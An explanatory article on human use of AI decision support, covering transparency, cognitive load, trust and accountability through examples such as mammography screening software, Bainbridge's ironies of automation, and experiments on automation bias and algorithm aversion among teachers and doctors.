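# Transparency, cognitive load, trust and accountability in AI-assisted human decision-making

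## What is AI decision support, and why does its design matter?

AI decision support is software that gives information, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. It helps doctors read scans, suggests routes to planners and informs parole decisions. The person who answers for the decision often cannot see how the software produced its output. Designers of these systems repeatedly face four problems: how much of the system's workings to show (transparency), how much mental work it saves or adds (cognitive load), how far people rely on it (trust), and who answers for the result (accountability). Much of the relevant research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which long focused on cockpits and industrial control rooms.

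### One mammogram

In breast cancer screening, a clinic takes two X-ray images (mammograms) of each breast of a woman who has no symptoms, and a radiologist decides whether to recall her for further tests. Some clinics also run the images through Transpara, a commercial program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It is a convolutional neural network, a kind of image-recognition model that learns from examples. The program searches the four images for soft-tissue lesions and for microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that can accompany a tumour. It marks each suspicious region and gives it a score from 1 to 100. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, the program then converts the highest of these scores into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole exam, using a look-up table that the manufacturer does not publish.

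The exam score is a ranking. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the manufacturer calibrates it so that roughly a tenth of exams receive each score. A 10 therefore puts a woman's exam in the top tenth, but it doesn't mean she probably has cancer. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have the disease. About 100 of the 1,000 exams would score 10, so even if all six cancers were among them, about 94 of those 100 women would not have cancer.

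*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes an American hospital that introduced Transpara, an AI tool for reading screening exams, in March 2024. The ten radiologists who used it had 5 to 21 years of experience, but none had used such a tool before. Its output was advisory, and the radiologist who read the exam made the final decision on whether to recall the patient.

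Suppose the program marks a spot in the left breast and scores the exam 10. The radiologist studies the spot, looks at earlier images, and decides whether to recall the patient. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The radiologist can fail to do this by dismissing a mark that sits on a tumour, by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark, or by missing a cancer after taking the absence of marks as an all-clear.

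### Advising and acting

Other medical software works without a clinician in the radiologist's role. LumineticsCore, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, diagnoses it without human oversight, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. An "artificial pancreas" automates treatment as well, with an algorithm that controls an insulin pump using readings from a glucose sensor. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes systems between advice and full automation, which make the medical decision themselves and ask for human input only in certain instances.

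The same program can be used to advise a person or to make a decision automatically. A screening service can show Transpara's marks to a radiologist as advice, or it can use the exam score to send a low-scoring mammogram to one radiologist instead of the usual two. The images and score are the same in both uses, but in the second the software determines how many radiologists read a woman's exam, and perhaps nobody reviews that choice case by case.

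In US law, transparency helps determine whether decision support software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some of this software from the device category in 2016. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software should enable professionals to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so mammography AI remains a regulated device no matter how clear its display is.

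### Stages, levels and the degree of automation

Automated systems differ in how much of the work they do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do a little or a lot of the work in any of these stages. The table applies the scheme to mammography, with some features invented to complete it.

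| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software sets this year's images beside last year's | Software marks the regions that deserve a look |
| Analysing it | Software scores each region separately | Software derives one score for the whole exam |
| Choosing an action | Software lists the options: recall, discharge, ask a colleague | Software picks one, which stands unless the radiologist objects |
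| Carrying it out | Software drafts a recall letter | Software sends the letter and books the appointment |

Transpara, as the American hospital uses it, does the work in the right-hand column of the top two rows and none of the work in the bottom two. A mark is already partly a judgement, so the line between gathering and analysing is blurred here. The scheme also applies outside radiology. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review, uses it for software that collects a patient's prescriptions, finds discrepancies between lists and helps to resolve them.

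Stage and level together determine a system's degree of automation. Other things being equal, the degree is higher if the system reaches a later stage or does more within a stage. This definition allows some systems to be ranked, but it does not quantify the differences between them, and it cannot rank every pair. For example, the definition does not settle whether a program that analyses images thoroughly but recommends nothing is more or less automated than one that analyses them crudely and then recommends recall.

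The person's role depends a good deal on whether the system only analyses the case or also suggests a choice. A radiologist who sees a score of "10" still has to work out what to do about it, whereas one who sees "recall" only has to agree or object.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that when a machine takes over part of a job, the work left to the person changes in kind and often becomes harder. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

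Her argument begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation is hard partly because skills fade without use and partly because the operator doesn't know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that people who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks that feel and must act quickly on minimal information. Because something unusual has just gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than average, but has less because automation has reduced their practice.

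Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because people cannot attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge also questioned how operators could judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. In her view, they can at most ask whether its decisions seem acceptable, and she called the monitoring task impossible where human judgement was too weak for the job in the first place. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

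Some of Bainbridge's argument about plant operators applies only weakly to radiologists, because someone who examines every image stays familiar with the case. But Bainbridge also discussed computers that give advice. She expected people who follow advice to react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and to get no practice in thinking.

The problem of the monitor applies here almost unchanged. If the program detects patterns too faint for the human eye, a radiologist who rejects a mark because nothing is visible there may be rejecting the kind of finding the hospital bought the program to make. The arrangement can still work because the radiologist may know things that the four images do not show, such as that a distortion in the tissue is a scar from an old operation. Two imperfect judgements based on different information can correct each other. This seems to be the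 best argument for decision support in general, but it holds only if the person forms their own judgement.

### Situation awareness

Bainbridge's operator lacked what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes this three-level definition from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. A failure at one level undermines the levels above it. In the mammogram example, the levels might be seeing a cluster of white specks, recognising that its shape suggests cancer, and judging what is likely to happen if the patient waits until the next screening round.

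People who work with an AI also need to be aware of whether it is working, what data it has, how confident its output is and how well it performs on cases like the present one. Some exams at the American hospital had no AI output for technical reasons, so an image without marks can mean either that the program found nothing or that it never ran. A display that doesn't distinguish the two makes a mistake at the lowest level more likely.

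Giving users more information solves only part of the problem. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the grounds that people can't stay aware of a system's state if they are passive.

### The four problems in the reading room

Transparency is the extent to which a person can see what a system is doing, why, and what should follow. An explanation is a form of transparency that gives the reasons for a particular piece of advice. Transpara's marks show where to look and its scores show how strongly to suspect cancer, but neither shows why. A radiologist cannot retrace even the last step of the calculation, because the table it uses is unpublished. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force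 Research Laboratory, separates the machine's output from how the user processes it and from the mental picture the user ends up with. A richer display, such as a coloured map laid over the breast image, could succeed as output without helping the radiologist judge when to doubt the program.

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. Human factors researchers usually call it mental workload. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. A low score from the software might let them move faster through the clear images. But each mark it adds is one more thing to check, and a radiologist who still reads the whole image must also resolve any disagreements with the software.

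Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers measure it by asking people. Reliance is what the person does with the advice (follow it, check it or reject it), which researchers can observe directly. Trust and reliance can easily differ. For example, a radiologist may say they have little trust in a program but still follow most of its marks at the end of a long shift. Whether a person trusts a system too much depends on its reliability, the share of cases in which its advice is right. A radiologist who has seen the program mark twenty harmless specks may dismiss the twenty-first mark, which is on a tumour. A colleague who has had better experience with the program may stop searching the unmarked parts of the image, which is a form of automation bias.

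Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Suppose the software gives an exam a score of 2, the radiologist passes it, and the woman turns out to have had a cancer that was visible on the exam. The radiologist signed the report, but the hospital chose the software and wrote the procedure, and only the manufacturer might be able to explain the low score. Whoever must explain the decision can therefore explain only part of it. Bainbridge described a similar mismatch in control rooms, where monitoring was "very boring but very responsible" and gave operators no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility required.

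Designers can't solve these problems separately, because a change that helps with one can make another worse. Written reasons for every mark would make the program more transparent but give radiologists more to read. Hiding all but the strongest marks would save effort but remove some hints that a careful radiologist could have used. If a hospital blames its radiologists for each marked cancer they dismissed, it can expect more recalls, regardless of how accurate the marks are. Even an accurate program can lead to bad decisions if the way people work with it is badly designed.

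### What machine learning changes

Much of the research behind these ideas concerned machines that follow rules written by their engineers. An engineer can often say when and why such a machine can fail. In machine learning, engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing the rules.

Errors are harder to foresee when users don't know what data an AI system learned from. Version 1.7 of the breast-screening software Transpara learned from more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, but the details of the training data are proprietary. A radiologist therefore cannot tell how many of those women had breast implants, for example, or whether to give the software's marks less weight for a patient who has them. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides from the US nuclear regulator (NRC),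 makes the general point that AI cannot handle many situations outside its training and that the limits of the training data often stay hidden. Researchers have to run tests even to find out whether the X-ray exposure setting changes the score, and in one case they used an artificial breast.

The reasons behind an output are also harder to state. The Air Force paper contrasts "white-box" models, such as a short decision tree that a person can follow from top to bottom, with "black-box" models such as deep neural networks. A deep network passes its input through layers of nodes, each of which combines numbers according to learned weights. A radiologist who could see every weight would still not know why the network produced its output. Hospitals accept black-box models because they are often more accurate, although the paper adds that the trade-off between accuracy and transparency is less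 simple than researchers used to think.

Updates can also change how a program behaves, even if it does not learn during use. The American hospital used version 1.7.4-A of Transpara, the German study of the program as a third reader used 1.7.3, and the study of exposure settings used 2.1.0. The German researchers cite the manufacturer for the claim that 1.7.3 has the same algorithm as 1.7.0, the version used in a well-known Swedish trial. What a radiologist has learned about how one version behaves may not be true of the next, even if the screen looks the same.

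Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds difficulties of its own, including limits that are hard to see. The older findings about people seem to hold, since human attention and memory are much as they were in 1983. Findings that depend on a machine having stable faults are less safe to apply to AI. Someone who works beside a conventional alarm for a year learns when it tends to go off for no reason. A radiologist can learn the same about Transpara, but that knowledge may no longer hold once the hospital installs a new version.

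## Why do people rely on an AI adviser too much or too little?

Trust partly explains why people follow bad advice and reject good advice. Human factors researchers built a good deal of theory on the idea that people who trust a machine too much follow it too often, while people who trust it too little ignore it, and part of that theory has held up. But people's stated trust is a fairly poor guide to how they use advice, and the same doctors can give a program too much weight in one respect and too little in another.

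### What trust rests on

Much of the later work starts from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which holds that trust matters in situations of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Uncertainty is essential because someone who could check every step of a calculation would not need to trust the program that performed it. Users of complex automation rarely have the time or knowledge to check, so they go by trust instead.

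Lee and See describe three bases of trust. Performance is what the machine does, including how often it has been right and how predictably it behaves. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is the one they intended. A radiologist who has watched screening software find several small cancers trusts it because of its performance. The same radiologist may hesitate because of its purpose when a patient arrives with a lump, since the manufacturer built it for women without symptoms.

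With machine learning, users can see very little of the process, so their trust has to depend on the system's performance and purpose. Evidence about performance can also be limited. Cancer is rare among screened women, and a radiologist may learn only much later, if at all, that the program was wrong about a particular woman.

On average, people's trust depends partly on the machine. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled correlations from 16 studies and found that trust correlated more strongly with features of the automation (0.41) than with features of the person using it (0.16).

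Lee and See also describe how well trust fits a machine in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Someone who expects a program to be right 95% of the time when it is right 87% of the time overtrusts it, and someone who expects 60% distrusts it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a hospital has one program that is right in 95% of cases and another that is right in 65%, and its doctors expect about 80% from both, their trust is correct on average but has no resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or moment rather than to the whole system. A doctor with specific trust might rely on a program's marks for calcium deposits but doubt its marks for soft-tissue lesions.

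### Misuse, disuse and two biases

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley define use as a person's choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is neglecting it when it would have helped. They define abuse as designers and managers automating a job without regard for how the people in it will then perform.

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused their navigation system in this sense when they kept relying on it after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Workers who silence an alarm because it has sounded falsely too often risk disuse. Most reliance on advice is less clear-cut, since a doctor, for example, can follow part of a recommendation or check it first. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as a choice between engaging and disengaging is a simplification.

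Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person relies on the system's output instead of doing their own checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants and distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it against other information, as when a radiologist recalls a patient because of a false mark. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to look again.

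Romeo and Conti's summary of earlier reviews attributes much of the overreliance on AI advice to cognitive overload. The harder advice is to verify, the more likely people are to accept it unverified. High accuracy can make this worse, because users of a program that is nearly always right learn that checking rarely finds an error, and then they miss the few errors it makes. People also tend to accept advice that agrees with their existing views.

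Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means rejecting a system's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. To show aversion, a researcher has to keep the advice the same and change only who seems to have given it. Otherwise, a doctor who rejects an AI's suggestion might do so because they ignore weak advice from any source, or because they have information that the program lacks.

### Advice that is right 87% of the time

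Suppose a person must choose between two options in each of 100 cases, and a decision aid recommends the right one in 87. If the person follows every recommendation, 87 decisions are right.

Suppose the person knows the aid is right 87% of the time and tries to match that record by following its advice in a random 87% of cases and choosing the opposite in the rest. They decide correctly when they follow good advice (0.87 × 0.87, or about 76% of cases) or reject bad advice (0.13 × 0.13, or about 2%). The total is roughly 77%, about ten points worse than always following the advice. Their reliance matches the aid's reliability exactly, but most of the advice they reject is good.

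Whether a person outperforms the aid depends on which recommendations they reject. A person who rejects 13 does better than the aid only if at least seven of those were wrong.

| What the person does in 100 cases | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 87 |
| Rejects 13 recommendations at random | about 77 |
| Rejects 13, of which 7 were wrong | 88 |
| Rejects exactly the 13 that were wrong | 100 |

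In a two-way choice, rejecting advice improves accuracy only in cases where the advice is wrong more than half the time. Good calibration doesn't help people find those cases. Someone who correctly expects the aid to be right 87% of the time still needs to recognize the cases where it is usually wrong, which in Lee and See's terms requires trust with resolution and specificity.

The arithmetic also complicates the idea of automation bias. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad should follow all of it, which means accepting all 13 wrong recommendations. An observer who looked only at those 13 cases would conclude that the person relied on the adviser far too much, even though they had chosen the best policy available to them. Accepting wrong advice is a failure of judgement only if the person had information that could have exposed the error, or could have got it with reasonable effort.

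Many real decisions have more than two options, so rejecting a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one. Some errors can also do more harm than others. A radiologist may sensibly call a woman back for more tests on a modest suspicion of cancer, because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

### Four influences on reliance

Wickens, Sargent and Walters (2024) proposed a model of what makes people depend on automated advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) lists the model's four influences: the aid's reliability, the problem's difficulty, the system's transparency and the degree of automation.

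People rely more on a more reliable aid, but not by as much as the added reliability would justify. So the better the aid, the further people tend to fall below the best level of reliance.

Difficult problems can either increase or reduce a person's reliance on the aid. A person who finds a problem hard may lean on the aid even when they could do better alone, which Wickens and a colleague have compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". But the aid also makes more mistakes on hard problems, and a person who notices them may rely on it less.

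Transparency often increases reliance, but the effect depends heavily on what the display shows. The degree of automation also affects reliance, though most of the research behind the model used aids that diagnose a situation without recommending an action.

Wickens and colleagues tested an aid called Caskade in a simulated navigation task. Students steered a ship to avoid another one approaching from the right. They had learned the usual rule for avoiding collisions, which is to pass behind the other ship, generally by turning right. Caskade advised them which way to turn and was correct 87% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues report that the students followed its advice 71% of the time, or 66% counting only advice to turn. The ships passed more than twice as far apart when students followed the advice as when they did not.

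The students' apparent under-reliance followed a pattern. They rejected advice mostly when Caskade recommended a left turn, which went against the rule they had learned. They also accepted 85% of its wrong recommendations, though that figure rests on far fewer trials. If both figures are right, the students accepted bad advice more often than good advice, so their rejections were less accurate than random ones would have been. The rule seems to have determined which advice they doubted, and it was a poor guide to when the aid was wrong.

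Pharmer and colleagues describe compliance as better calibrated when it is closer to the aid's reliability. With two options to choose from, raising compliance from 71% to 87% would help these students only because they would follow more good advice. Following all the advice would help them even more, unless they learned to choose well which advice to reject.

In a later experiment with 56 students, Pharmer and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty. Caskade's advice was always right on easy problems, but wrong on 27% of medium ones and 41% of hard ones. Compliance fell from 81% on easy problems to 73% on medium and 64% on hard ones, although the researchers had expected students to rely on Caskade more when problems were hard. They suggest that students noticed the errors and lost trust. That is plausible, but students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment could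 not show whether it fell as difficulty rose. Even on the easy problems, where Caskade was always right, students rejected about a fifth of its advice.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust does not govern reliance closely, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace much of this experimental work. Patton and Wickens (2024) pooled studies that had measured both and, as Pharmer and colleagues report, found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted an aid and how much they depended on it. In experiments that varied the aid's reliability, the change had more than twice as large an effect on trust as on reliance. People who see an aid get worse therefore report less trust in it but change their behaviour much less.

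The link was closer in the ship experiments, where correlations between trust and compliance ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. Even so, differences in trust accounted for only about 20% to 45% of the differences in compliance.

Workload and self-confidence are two reasons why people's reliance on an aid may not match their trust in it. A person who trusts an aid highly may still reject its advice often if they trust their own judgment more. This is consistent with Lee and See's account, in which trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Raising or lowering people's trust may therefore do little to change how much they rely on an aid.

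### Letting wrong advice stand

In three experiments published in 2026, working professionals received advice. In two of them, the advice was wrong and the participants could have found that out.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had answered four of five items correctly and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had answered only one correctly and deserved a 2. A list beside the work showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. They assigned both this label and the harsh or lenient version at random.

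The outcome was the gap between the teacher's own mark and the fair one. In the harsh version, the gap averaged about 1.4 points under the colleague label and 1.6 under the AI label. After adjustment for differences among the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. In the lenient version, the gaps were 1.9 and 1.8 points. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

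The baseline is at least as striking as the 22%, which has attracted most of the attention. Teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake still ended up well away from the fair mark, even though the answers had been checked for them and the error was only three points. Much of the deference was to a number already on the page. The AI label increased this deference somewhat, and only when the number was too low.

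Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had set their own marks, so the teachers' ratings may partly be a way to justify those marks. The paper also seems inconsistent, because it reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions but attributes the harsh result to the AI label raising perceived ability.

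Goulas and colleagues gave teachers a single case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians 60 cases and immediate feedback, which should make a bad adviser easier to spot. The physicians, recruited online, treated fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

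In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. They therefore withheld it from nearly half of the others, whose chance of recovery it would have raised by 50 percentage points. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest, when the correct answer was 50 for both groups.

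In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

Part of the problem was that the physicians' choices affected what evidence they saw. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to learn how such patients fare without the drug. But limited evidence cannot fully explain the problem, because in the second experiment most physicians did not make a comparison they could have made. A typical physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate.

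It is less clear how much of this is specific to AI. Every physician saw the AI label, so the experiment does not show how they would have treated a classification from a senior colleague. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in internet volunteers, with a classification that the researchers did not attribute to an AI. Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to an official-looking system may be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease. That defence weakens as the physicians see more patients, and it is weakest for their final judgements, which they made after seeing 60 outcomes.

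### Discounting good advice

In the third experiment, doctors gave an AI too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 primary care doctors from about a fifth of Danish clinics for *AI adoption by human experts*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. Each doctor read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, and then received another piece of evidence and estimated again. Some doctors learned that the evidence was the result of a dipstick, a cheap urine test they use routinely, and others that it was the prediction of an equally accurate AI tool.

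Doctors shifted their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. About a third barely changed their estimates in response to the AI. These doctors tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but in the records the researchers could link, they did not prescribe differently or provide worse care than the others.

Doctors who did take account of the AI responded to a positive prediction about as much as probability theory requires, but far too little to a negative one. The dipstick result used for comparison detects about 81% of infections and correctly clears about 58% of patients who have none. A doctor who thinks an infection is as likely as not should therefore move to about 66% after a positive result and to about 25% after a negative one, so the negative result is more informative. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI. As a result,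 they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI prediction than after an equally informative negative dipstick. After positive results, the source made no difference to prescribing.

The same doctors also gave evidence too much weight. In one part of the experiment, the AI's prediction already took the dipstick result into account, and the researchers told the doctors so. The doctors saw both results and still updated almost as if the two were independent, so they counted the dipstick twice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, reports that radiologists in an earlier experiment also gave the AI's predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap with what they already knew.

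The Danish result may not be algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the study compared an AI with a chemical test, not with a person. The doctors also had years of practice with the test and none with the tool, so unfamiliarity could explain much of the gap. Their comments are consistent with both aversion and unfamiliarity. Many said they did not understand how the tool turned data into a diagnosis, and doctors who doubted its transparency were more likely to ignore it.

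### What clinicians say and what they do

In surveys, most clinicians describe themselves as cautious about AI advice. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at an American hospital group. Three-quarters said they would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 44% said they would for a critically ill one, and 79% agreed that over-reliance endangers patients. In an older survey, *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students said a physician's judgement should prevail over a well-tested algorithm. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, cites 18 studies in which majorities of 64% to 86% expected physicians who disagreed with an AI to keep their own judgement or consult a senior colleague.

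The Danish doctors who ignored the AI behaved much as these answers would predict, but the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments did not. In the first experiment, neither a physician's general view of AI nor their rating of this particular system predicted how much they let the labels influence their treatment decisions. The Greek teachers were unenthusiastic about AI marking and on average rated its ethical acceptability below the midpoint of the scale, yet as a group they corrected the AI's harsh marks less than they corrected a colleague's.

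The surveys cover what a doctor should do when they disagree with an AI, but such disagreement may be less common than it seems, because it requires the doctor to have already reached a view. Someone who reads the AI's output before forming a view may never notice a disagreement. They can sincerely claim to put their own judgement first while rarely having one that is independent of the AI.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 studies, of which 16 were purely qualitative and four were surveys. Health workers in these studies said that transparency, training and proven reliability would raise their trust. These findings are useful to a hospital that wants its staff to accept a system, but they are much weaker evidence about whether staff will catch the system's mistakes.

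### Why both errors are real

The experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they put people in different positions. The Danish doctors knew the disease well and had committed to an estimate before seeing the AI's prediction. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study faced an invented disease and saw the AI's label before learning anything else about each patient. People might naturally stick to their own opinion in the first case and adopt the AI's in the second. This is a conjecture from comparing the experiments, none of which varied only the order of advice and judgement.

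In two studies, people accepted bad news from an AI more readily than good news. Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when the mark was too low, but not when it was too high. Danish doctors gave full weight to an AI prediction of infection and too little to a prediction that there was none. Two experiments on such different tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and errors of omission show the opposite pattern, since a radiologist who stops searching an image because the AI hasn't marked it is accepting good news. An absence of marks may affect people differently from an explicit all-clear, because it gives the radiologist no specific claim to doubt.

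Expertise does not reliably prevent people from relying on AI too much or too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people used an AI to help them judge tutors' responses to students. Those with no tutoring experience followed the advice more consistently and became more accurate as a result, while experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. Among the Greek teachers, years of experience made no significant difference. The AI label's effect was clearest among those who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

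Expertise in a task may make people rely less on an AI adviser, while familiarity with the technology may make them rely on it more. Some people, such as young specialists, can have both. Experts reject advice that conflicts with their own opinions, which helps only if they have knowledge that the program lacks. People at ease with technology may find it easier to accept the program's advice.

An average can hide these differences. The 41% shortfall among the Danish doctors combines the results of a third who hardly used the AI with those of others who used it but misread it. Urging every doctor to trust the tool more might help those who ignore it, but the others would still count the dipstick result twice.

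## Does showing how the system works lead to better decisions?

Many of the Danish doctors could not follow how the AI tool worked. Showing users more information is the obvious remedy, and experiments partly support it. Extra information often helps people accept good advice, but it less reliably helps them reject bad advice. Some of it also raises their opinion of the system without indicating when the system is wrong.

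### Seeing through and seeing into

Engineers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In the first sense, a machine is transparent when people hardly notice it. For example, an operator who steers a distant robot over a fast link, with a wide view of the scene and good feedback through the controls, can act almost as if no machine were in between. Research on decision support nearly always uses the second sense, in which designers make a machine's workings visible.

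A design can be transparent in one sense but not the other. If software sharpened every mammogram without notice before the radiologist opened it, the radiologist could work as though the software weren't there, but would have no way to tell if the sharpening had removed a faint lesion.

### One recommendation at three levels

Designers who want a system to be transparent have to decide what it should show. To guide that choice, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory (2014) proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, in which an "agent" is a program or robot that acts with some independence. The model draws on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and Lee and See's three bases of trust, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017).

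Level 1 of the model covers the system's goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds the results it expects and how uncertain they are. The table shows one recommendation at each level. The wording is invented, but the task comes from *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). A person must choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to search an area. The vehicle should arrive quickly, avoid detection and use little fuel, and the importance of each aim varies by mission.

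| Level | What the display adds | What the user might read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and proposed action | Send the ground vehicle to search the area. |
| 2 | Reasoning | Escaping discovery and saving fuel count for 40% each, speed for 20%. The ground vehicle is harder to discover and uses less fuel. The aircraft is faster. |
| 3 | Expected results and uncertainty | The ground vehicle should arrive in 32 minutes. A thunderstorm on the aircraft's route would add about 14 minutes to its flight, though the storm may clear. |

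A user who sees only Level 1 can agree or disagree but has nothing to check. Level 2 lets the user compare the percentages with the mission's priorities. Level 3 allows a further check because the user also has a map. If the map shows a second storm that is missing from the display, the program has probably left it out of its calculation.

An earlier review cited by van de Merwe and colleagues found that experimenters disagreed about what kind of information belonged to each level. Two experiments comparing Level 1 with Level 3 may therefore have shown people quite different things. Each level also includes the content of the levels below it, so it is hard to tell which item on a full display made the difference.

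Showing more levels of information about a system does not always help. Bhaskara reviewed five early studies and found that information about a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of the studies further information made it worse. In the one study that measured situation awareness, people understood more when the display added the system's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but the benefit disappeared when it also added uncertainty.

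### Catching mistakes is harder than accepting good advice

Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people 120 missions each. For some people, the program supplied accurate information and the right recommendation 65% of the time, and for others, 90% of the time. Some saw roughly Levels 1 and 2, and others saw all three levels. After choosing a vehicle, participants also had to say whether the program's information was accurate, so the researchers could tell informed decisions from lucky ones.

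People with the fuller display decided more accurately and faster. The extra information also eliminated the usual tendency to reject too much of a mediocre adviser's good advice. But people who used the better program, the 90% one, still tended to accept its rare mistakes, even though the display gave them enough information to find them. The researchers suspect that the program's good record discouraged checking. If so, displaying more information won't help much, because the people who need it aren't looking at it.

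*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions with a program that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display again made decisions more accurate and faster. But the paper also describes two earlier experiments in which fuller displays made people more willing to agree with the program. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, mostly by accepting more right advice. In a third experiment, people with more information became worse at rejecting wrong advice.

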